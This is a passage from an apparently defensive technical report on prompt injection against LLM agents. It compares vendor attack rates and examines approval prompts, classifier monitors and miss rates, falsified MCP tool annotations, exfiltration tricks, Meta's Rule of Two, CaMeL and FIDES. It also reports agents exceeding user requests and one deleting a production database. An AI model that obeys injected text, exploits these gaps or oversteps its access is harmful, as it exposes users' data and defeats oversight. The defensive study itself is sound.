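The safeguards were the probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for browsing. Even if the 129 scenarios in the last row were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that row. The probes don't help every model equally. With Claude Mythos 5 in coding, they barely changed the share of successful attempts, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance.

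In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. In another test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra never did.

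A model's resistance to hidden instructions in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Superalign, citing Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding test after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Developers also differ in how much they publish. In a comparison of models from the first half of 2026, VentureBeat found published injection tests for four settings from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none from Google. None of the published rates measures a model connected to a firm's own database through a server the firm wrote.

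Security vendors report worse results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company claims it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such failures, but its tasks are closer to what companies use agents for.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

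If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Astra's 99.79% resistance rate leaves a 0.21% chance per attempt, so an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success.

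Comparison with measured rates shows that real attempts are rarely independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

| Model | Success of one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
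| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk here because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario worked, so an attacker would have had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten tries. If every attempt had had the same chance, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about nine scenarios instead of one.

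The average rate therefore matters less to a firm than whether its own set-up resembles the vulnerable scenario. The firm can't find that out by repeating a test on similar scenarios.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p with every attempt, and one who already has a text that works may need only a single attempt. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks transferred between models. If many firms use the same model in similar ways, their systems may fail at the same time.

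The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on where they put the text. Sending the support firm 100 strange tickets may attract attention. But if 100 agents read one text on a public web page, the attacker gets 100 attempts without being seen to try more than once.

### Whether reasoning makes a model harder to fool

OpenAI argues that reasoning helps its models apply safety rules and resist attempts to bypass those rules. A model that writes out its steps can notice that an instruction in a ticket has nothing to do with the employee's request. But it can also add a false requirement to its plan as it reasons, as the earlier tests of Qwen3 with poisoned tool descriptions suggested.

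Anthropic's results for its own models, without additional safeguards, point in both directions:

| Model and setting | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | 6.04% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browsing | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.41% | 0.56% |
| Claude Opus 5, browsing | 4.30% | 3.70% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the attack success rate by more than half in coding but almost doubled it in browsing. The difference probably comes from the attacks, since the coding test reused attacks that Shade had developed on earlier models, while the browsing attacks came from professional testers. More thought makes a clumsy command easier to spot but may make a plausible intermediate step more convincing. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the attacks, researchers would have to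 develop new attacks against each mode. They would also have to vary how long the model reasons, since these tests only switch reasoning on or off.

Greater capability does not reliably protect a model either. In a competition, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found agents vulnerable regardless of their size or capability. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two. In Anthropic's browsing test, however, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against the powerful Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5, both with reasoning on. Training against injections evidently matters more than general ability.

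Greater capability can also help an attack succeed. A weaker model may try to follow a hidden instruction and fail, which many tests count as resistance. A stronger model may complete a harmful sequence of actions that nobody spelled out. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with auto mode on, and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger then built a website for a targeted attack, which worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

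The attacker's site put obstacles in the way of an ordinary request to summarize a page, and the model ran the attacker's code while trying to get around them. The site never told the model to do anything harmful. Ranking instructions by source and using a classifier to look for commands both offer little protection here, because the attack contains no command for them to reject.

### What a low success rate is worth

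Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how a firm has set up its model, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. On this view, lowering the success rate makes attacks take more effort and protects many users from the cruder ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate for an earlier model, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's guide for developers warns that agents can still be tricked with every recommended measure in place, and advises developers to be careful about what access they give agents.

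Critics such as Willison object to treating any such rate as a security boundary. A database blocks every deletion by a role without delete permission, but a trained model refuses only most harmful requests, and attackers can search for the exceptions. Testing can't rule these out because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is secure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* therefore argues that application code should check every tool call against the logged-in user's rights, however well the model scores.

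For the support assistant, narrowing access reduces the expected loss far more than using a more resistant model, assuming a successful attack exposes every customer record the assistant can reach. By OpenAI's internal figures, an attack on Astra with the shared administrator key would expose an average of 84 records (0.21% of 40,000). An attack on a model that resists only 96.23% of injections, but uses an employee's own access to 25 customers, would expose an average of about one. The better model reduces the expected loss by a factor of 18, and the narrower access reduces it by a factor of 1,600. The reduction from narrower access stays the same even if an attacker finds a text that works every time.

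## Approval prompts, tool lists and logs

A host can also let users and administrators choose which tools the model sees, which calls need a person's approval and what records are kept. How much protection these settings provide depends on what an approval prompt shows and how carefully people read it.

### Settings in OpenAI's API

By default, OpenAI's API requires approval for every call to an MCP server. When the model requests a call, the API returns an `mcp_approval_request` record containing the server's label, the tool's name and the complete arguments. The call runs only after the developer's program sends an approval. OpenAI's guide is undated, but its examples use GPT-6 Astra, so it describes the API in September 2026 or later.

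The developer's program could show the approval request to an employee or approve every request automatically, and the API can't distinguish between the two.

Developers can adjust the default with two settings. `require_approval` can switch approval off for a whole server or only for named tools. `allowed_tools` lists the tools to import, and the model doesn't receive the descriptions of the others. This saves context and removes functions the task doesn't need, but it doesn't limit what the remaining tools can do, so `run_query` would still accept any SQL. The list also applies only to this host, not to anyone who calls the server directly.

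OpenAI suggests that developers can skip approvals once they trust a server. That is reasonable if the concern is that the server's operator will misuse the data, but less so if the concern is hidden instructions. Even a server run by an honest operator returns tickets written by strangers, which can contain such instructions.

### Who decides in ChatGPT and Notion

ChatGPT's rules for adding a server depend on the subscription. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, only administrators and owners can add one to a Business workspace. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, administrators can let selected members connect and test servers, but only administrators and owners can publish them to colleagues. OpenAI's documents conflict on individual subscribers. *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says Pro accounts can use only tools that read,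 while the undated *ChatGPT Developer mode* says Plus and Pro accounts can also use tools that write.

When an administrator approves a server for the workspace, ChatGPT stores a snapshot of the server's tools. If the operator later changes a tool's definition, the change takes effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes it. ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that a server needs review, so they may first learn of a change when calls begin to fail.

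According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* (as of November 2026), administrators can switch reading and writing on or off separately for many connected services and decide whether future functions start switched on. For other services, they can only allow or block the whole service. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) also describes limits on tool arguments, such as a list of domains to which an email tool may send.

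The undated OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for approval prompts:

| Setting | When the model reads data | When it changes something |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Prompt | Prompt |
| Allow read actions | No prompt | Prompt |
| Allow low-risk actions | No prompt if ChatGPT rates the risk as low | No prompt if ChatGPT rates the risk as low |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No prompt |

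The third setting applies unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. ChatGPT may then ask for approval before taking a riskier action, or refuse to take it. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending a message, so `post_reply` would probably trigger a prompt, but the firm can't be certain. The June white paper described a stricter rule that required confirmation for every external write. A firm that relied on that description should check its settings.

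Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, has similar controls for its AI agents. According to its undated guide *Security best practices for Agent connections*, workspace owners decide whether to enable custom servers, and users can disable individual tools. By default, an agent needs confirmation before using any tool that isn't read-only. For agents that run in the background, when nobody may be there to answer a prompt, Notion recommends a test period first, with the strictest settings and a person reviewing each call.

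### Tool annotations

A server can tell the host that a tool is read-only through annotations, which are labels in the tool's definition. MCP has four that describe behaviour:

| Annotation | What it claims | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
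| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

The defaults are cautious, but they apply only when an annotation is missing. Servers annotate their own tools, so a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. ChatGPT's developer mode accepts `readOnlyHint` and treats only tools without it as able to write, so a false annotation can remove the confirmation prompt. An honest developer can also wrongly describe a tool as read-only. ProxySQL's `run_sql_readonly`, for example, accepted queries that changed data.

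A tool with an accurate read-only label can still expose private data. The translation company could correctly mark `translate` as read-only because it changes nothing, but each call sends the company a customer's ticket.

When developers first proposed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use information it knew it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the specification treats every annotation as a hint and requires hosts to distrust hints from untrusted servers. MCP's maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox. They also wrote in March 2026 that no host displayed annotations in its approval prompts. Notion displays annotations in an agent's settings but doesn't verify them for custom servers.

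The support firm wrote its own server, so it has no reason to suspect that the labels are deliberately false. It can also make the read-only label on `run_query` accurate by giving the tool a read-only database account.

### What an approval prompt shows

Suppose the employee has to approve every call. When the model asks to fetch the open tickets, she sees the SQL but not the tickets, because the query hasn't run yet. The request looks the same whether or not one of the tickets contains an attack, so even a careful person would be right to approve it, and any hidden instruction would then enter the model's context.

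She gets another chance when the model acts on the instruction. A query for every customer's payments would look strange to someone who reads SQL, but many support employees don't. The prompt for `post_reply` shows a ticket number and the text of the reply. She would notice a list of 50 strangers' addresses in the reply, but if it contained only one other customer's address, she might assume it belonged to the ticket's author, because the prompt doesn't show which record it came from.

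Attackers can also make a leak harder to see. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen messages were outside the visible part of the window. ChatGPT's developer mode lets users expand a call and inspect the full arguments. This would help in the WhatsApp case, but less against ZombieAgent, where each request revealed only one character.

Developer mode also lets users approve a tool for the rest of the conversation. Later calls to that tool run without a prompt, whatever their arguments contain.

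A firm that builds its own host can design a better approval prompt. The prompt could show the ticket author's name and customer number beside the draft reply, and highlight any details that came from another customer's record. The employee could then check the reply against this information.

### How often people approve

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may also have rejected plans because they preferred another approach.

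Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for an experiment presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

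The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting real systems may be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a customer's address in an ordinary reply would be harder to notice. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making automated approval the default.

Many users have turned off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed these checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

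### Approval by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier mentioned earlier replaces most approval prompts. Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files in the user's project. For everything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is meant to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it reviews the call again, this time reasoning in writing, which removes most false alarms. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

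The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that hidden instructions in them can't reach the classifier, and removes Claude's explanations so that they can't influence the decision.

In a test on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. The share of dangerous actions it missed varied much more between tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote attacks for one of these tests. The independent study *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the study's results.

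| Dangerous actions tested | Cases | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Not given | 7% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attempts to steal data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Actions in ambiguous tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% | Machine Heart |

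The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 81% is high partly because some risky actions were file edits, which auto mode allowed without sending them to the classifier.

The classifier seems to work best when an action is plainly outside the user's request. That is a problem for the support assistant, because "work through the open tickets" could cover almost any query or reply. The classifier could probably detect that answering one ticket doesn't require querying every customer's payments. But without tool results, it couldn't check whose address was in a reply. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool results keeps hidden instructions away from the classifier.

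Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for risky work.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable automated review mode. In the test of 72 attack scenarios described in the previous section, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automated review.

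Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and on 22 October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Administrators can set a different default for Claude Code or turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Approving 300 calls a day

Suppose the support assistant makes 300 calls a day: 180 to `run_query`, 20 to `translate` and 100 to `post_reply`. If the employee spends 20 seconds on each prompt, approving every call takes 100 minutes. If only `post_reply` needs her approval, she can finish in 33 minutes, or spend a minute on each reply and take the same 100 minutes.

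| What goes wrong | Approving all 300 calls | Approving only `post_reply` |
|---|---|---|
| A reply lists many customers' records | Visible in the query and the reply | Visible in the reply |
| A reply includes one other customer's address | Visible, but easy to mistake for the author's | The same, with more time to check |
| `run_query` copies records into the attacker's ticket | Visible to someone who reads SQL | No prompt |
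| `run_query` deletes the payments table | Visible to someone who reads SQL | No prompt |
| `translate` receives other customers' details | Visible in the arguments | No prompt |
| An image address in the model's answer carries data out | No prompt | No prompt |

Requiring approval for every call covers more kinds of harm in principle, but it also causes more fatigue. As a rough illustration, suppose the employee catches 17% of dangerous calls in her first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's experiment. If dangerous calls are spread evenly through the day, she would catch 7% of them on average with 300 prompts and 11% with 100. Both figures are too low to rely on, though support staff may do better or worse than the testers in that experiment.

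The firm can close the four gaps in the last column without asking the employee to approve every query. The read-only database account and the block on outside images, described earlier, close three of them. Requiring approval for `translate` closes the fourth and adds only 20 prompts. In OpenAI's API, the firm would exempt only `run_query` from approval, and the employee would see 120 prompts a day, one for each call that sends text outside the firm.

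### What to log

If a leak gets past the employee, the firm needs a record of the calls to find out which customers it affects. The NSA recommends logging every call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. For a call to `post_reply`, a useful record might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What the firm can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation | 14:02, conversation 881 | Which calls belong to the same task |
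| Identity | The employee and her database role | Whose permissions the call used |
| Tool | `post_reply`, with a hash of its definition | Whether the definition had changed |
| Arguments | Ticket 5817 and the full reply | What data left and where it went |
| Result | Posted | Whether the call succeeded |
| Approval | The employee, after two seconds | Whether she had time to read the reply |

For `run_query`, the result matters more, because investigators need the text of the tickets to find a hidden instruction. A hash can prove that a saved copy is unchanged, but they can't recover the text from it.

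A log of full arguments and results is a second copy of customers' private data. OpenAI's undated developer guide, *Security & Privacy*, recommends removing personal details before logging and, where possible, not storing raw prompts. This partly conflicts with the NSA's advice to record exact arguments. As a compromise, the firm could use customer numbers instead of names in the general log and keep the full text for a limited time, with access restricted to investigators.

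According to the June white paper, ChatGPT's logs for large customers record the user, the service, the conversation, and the input and output of a call. OpenAI's sample record for a document search contains only the titles and links of the results, so it would identify the documents but not a hidden instruction inside one. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, log coverage depends on the service, the product and the workspace's settings.

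OpenAI keeps these log files for 30 days, so a firm that discovers a leak after six weeks needs its own copy. API calls are also available for 30 days if the developer has switched on storage. A firm that has arranged for OpenAI to retain none of its data must keep its own log from the start.

A log can't undo a call, and it may record the call too late for anyone to stop it. ChatGPT's logs can take up to half an hour to record an event, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. After an attack, the firm can use the log to decide which customers to notify, which tokens to revoke and which other tickets to search for the same text. If the attack is still under way, an alert may limit the damage, for example one triggered when an employee's account requests hundreds of customer records in an hour.

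In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, because the protocol leaves the details of logging to developers. The guidance gives no figures, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

The NSA also found that a server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data after the user has approved it, without a new approval. Users often don't learn of the change. ChatGPT's snapshots prevent unapproved changes to the tool definitions of custom servers in a workspace, but not to the code behind them. For other connected services, according to the June white paper, allowing all read actions automatically turns on a setting that also allows future ones. Administrators can turn this setting off. If the support firm logs a hash of the tool definition with every call, it can at least determine when a definition changed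 and review the calls that followed.

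## Restricting which data can reach which tool

A firm can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the model can then do. Ordinary code between the model and its tools can check where data came from and where a call would send it. This code doesn't interpret the text, so an attacker can't get past it with better wording.

### Separate sessions and outbound limits

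The simplest measure is to keep private data and untrusted text in separate sessions, so that no context contains both. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, would be in one group, and the organization would strictly control access to tools for health or financial records.

Separating sessions works only if nothing carries text between them. An employee can undo the separation by pasting a web page into the wrong chat, and so can a chat program's memory feature if it is shared across sessions.

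The support assistant can't completely separate tickets from customer records, because each answer depends on both. The firm could have one session read the ticket and pass a request to a second session that can use the database. A free-text summary can carry a hidden instruction into the second session, but a request limited to a ticket number and one of five complaint types leaves almost no room for one.

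Firms can also send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific web addresses and access methods, as the NSA advises. If the proxy also covers the employee's chat program, it stops the model from leaking data through an image on an attacker's site. It can't stop a leak through `post_reply`, which writes to the firm's own website, because the proxy has to allow that destination and has no way to check which customer's details a reply should contain.

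### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have "another reliable means of validation".

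The rule also covers attacks that change or delete data without stealing any, because [B] includes sensitive systems and [C] includes changes.

Meta gives an example for each permitted pair. A travel assistant that reads the web and has access to the user's private details needs confirmation for every booking and can't visit URLs it has constructed itself. A research assistant that browses and fills in forms runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only material from trusted authors.

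An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. But text from the internet is still in its context, so a developer who follows this example should also remove the agent's ability to change those systems.

The support assistant has all three properties. A read-only database account and an employee who approves every reply would make it comply with the rule, but the protection would depend on the employee. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects that requiring approval shifts the burden to the user, and that removing a property instead limits what the agent can do. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that approval works poorly for agents that run in the background. It also says the rule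 doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer.

The rule is also coarse because it applies to whole sessions. Once the assistant has read one stranger's ticket and one customer record, it can't send even a standard acknowledgement without approval. A more precise rule would require tracking individual pieces of data.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

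Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches a label to every value and checks the labels before a program acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to AI agents at Microsoft. Their labels can record whether a value is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the set R of people who may read it. When a program derives a new value from two others, it combines their labels:

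(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂), where T ⊔ T = T and any combination with U gives U

A result that combines two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so the host gives the output the combined label of the whole context. The host then applies one or both of these rules before a call:

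- Trusted action: a call that changes something may run only if the context and the arguments are trusted.
- Permitted flow: a call that sends information may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

Suppose the support assistant handles only the ticket from the woman who believes the firm charged her twice. The firm knows which customer she is from her login. The table shows how the context's label changes as the assistant reads more, and whether the assistant may then call `post_reply` on her ticket.

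| Latest addition to the context | Context's label | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Allowed | Allowed |
| The woman's ticket | Untrusted, staff and the woman | Blocked | Allowed |
| Her payments | Untrusted, staff and the woman | Blocked | Allowed |
| Another customer's payments | Untrusted, staff only | Blocked | Blocked |

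Under the trusted-action rule, the host blocks `post_reply` once the assistant has read the ticket. This stops any attack that uses a reply, but it also blocks legitimate replies, such as one saying that a refund is on its way. The assistant must read a ticket to answer it, so the rule prevents it from doing its main job.

The permitted-flow rule allows the honest answer and blocks a reply based on another customer's payments. A hidden instruction could still cause a rude or false reply, but it couldn't reveal another customer's records this way.

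This works only if the assistant handles one customer at a time. If it fetches all open tickets at once, only staff may read everything in the context, so the host blocks every reply, including legitimate ones. The host would also block `translate` unless the firm adds the translation company to the list of those who may read tickets. If the firm adds a refund tool under the trusted-action rule, the assistant can't issue a refund in response to a ticket, even if the customer is entitled to one.

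The labels must come from a reliable source. If the firm's code took the customer's identity from the name in the ticket, an attacker could write the woman's name and be allowed to read her payments.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

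1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It hasn't seen any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model can't call tools. It returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
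4. The interpreter stores the value with labels that record its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

For one ticket, the support assistant's plan might look like this, with `ask_reader` standing for a question to the quarantined model:

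```
ticket   = get_ticket(5817)
month    = ask_reader("Which month is this about?", ticket)
payments = get_payments(ticket.customer, month)
reply    = ask_reader("Draft an answer", ticket, payments)
post_reply(5817, reply)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines before the interpreter fetches the ticket, so an instruction hidden in the ticket can't add a line that fetches every customer's payments. The instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which could then return the wrong month or a misleading draft.

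The labels are still necessary because an attacker can change the data in a correctly chosen call. For example, if a plan took the recipient's email address from the text of a ticket, the attacker could supply their own. The interpreter would label the address as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy could block private data from being sent there.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that would never appear in the plan. Separating the two models generally defeats these attacks without any labels, so the policies matter mainly for the other 47, where the plan's own tools could do what the attacker wanted.

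With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but many attacked runs did not finish. It completed 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. With the policies off, one model resisted 138 of 141 attacks in the harder group.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended agent.

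### What CaMeL doesn't protect

CaMeL can't detect whether a document's content is deceptive. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a file instructs, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the user asked the agent to follow the file, labels can prevent the payment only by blocking every payment that relies on such a file. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of information-flow control in general, and CaMeL's developers placed the case outside the attacks they meant to stop.

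An attacker may also influence which part of a plan runs. For example, a plan might check payments if a ticket is about a double charge and close the account if the customer wants to leave. An attacker who writes the ticket can influence which branch the interpreter takes but can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering, and its design doesn't prevent it.

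Garby and colleagues found two ways private information can leak despite CaMeL's labels. The first occurs when the interpreter skips code. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the variable as secret, even though "yes" now reveals that the balance is high. The plan could then leak this by sending an email whenever the variable is "yes".

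The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, such as whether a balance exceeds a certain amount. A program that keeps retrying with different amounts could recover the whole number. Both leaks depend on what the plan contains, so an attacker who can only write tickets would find them hard to use.

For user-defined servers, poisoned tool descriptions are a larger gap. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that CaMeL and similar systems assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. The planning model has to read the tool descriptions to know what the tools do before it writes a plan, so a malicious server could influence the plan itself. The firm therefore still has to vet each server and pin its definitions.

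Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks each call only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a firm requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, the extension can immediately reject a plan without an approval step. CaMeL would detect the problem only after the agent had spent time and tokens on the earlier steps. When a plan fails the check, the extension sends the planning model the sequence of steps that broke the rule so that the model can repair the plan.

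### FIDES

In FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, the planning model chooses each step after the previous one, as in an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. If a tool returns a value that would make the context less trusted, the host stores the value and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

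When the next step depends on the variable's contents, the model can open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted and may block later calls. Alternatively, it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker control over only one bit, so a firm may decide to let the agent act on it. For example, the support assistant could learn whether a ticket concerns a double charge without reading the ticket.

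In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted values in variables reduced this to 21. Some attacks still succeeded because the model could open the variables and continue. With the policies on, no attack succeeded. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but Costa and colleagues judged harmless or misclassified, such as calls the policy had blocked.

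FIDES controls where data goes but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a private test result is positive, the clinic can infer the result from the booking. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing such inferences would block too many useful calls.

FIDES can be much more expensive than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares them on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer, with up to five attempts per task. CaMeL cost $5.40 in total and FIDES $76.07. FIDES used about 52 million input tokens against 3 million for CaMeL, probably because it called the planning model again at each step. The difference may be smaller for short database tasks.

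### How much usefulness the rules cost

The main objection to these systems is that they stop agents from doing legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured this by running AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without attacks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed.

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
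|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Adding labels and policies halved the ordinary agent's average task completion rate, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. Some of FIDES's failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

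A better model can't recover all of the loss, because in some tasks the next step depends on untrusted text. This is true of 5% of the office tasks, but about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. The support assistant's work resembles the Slack and banking tasks, since each ticket determines what the assistant should do.

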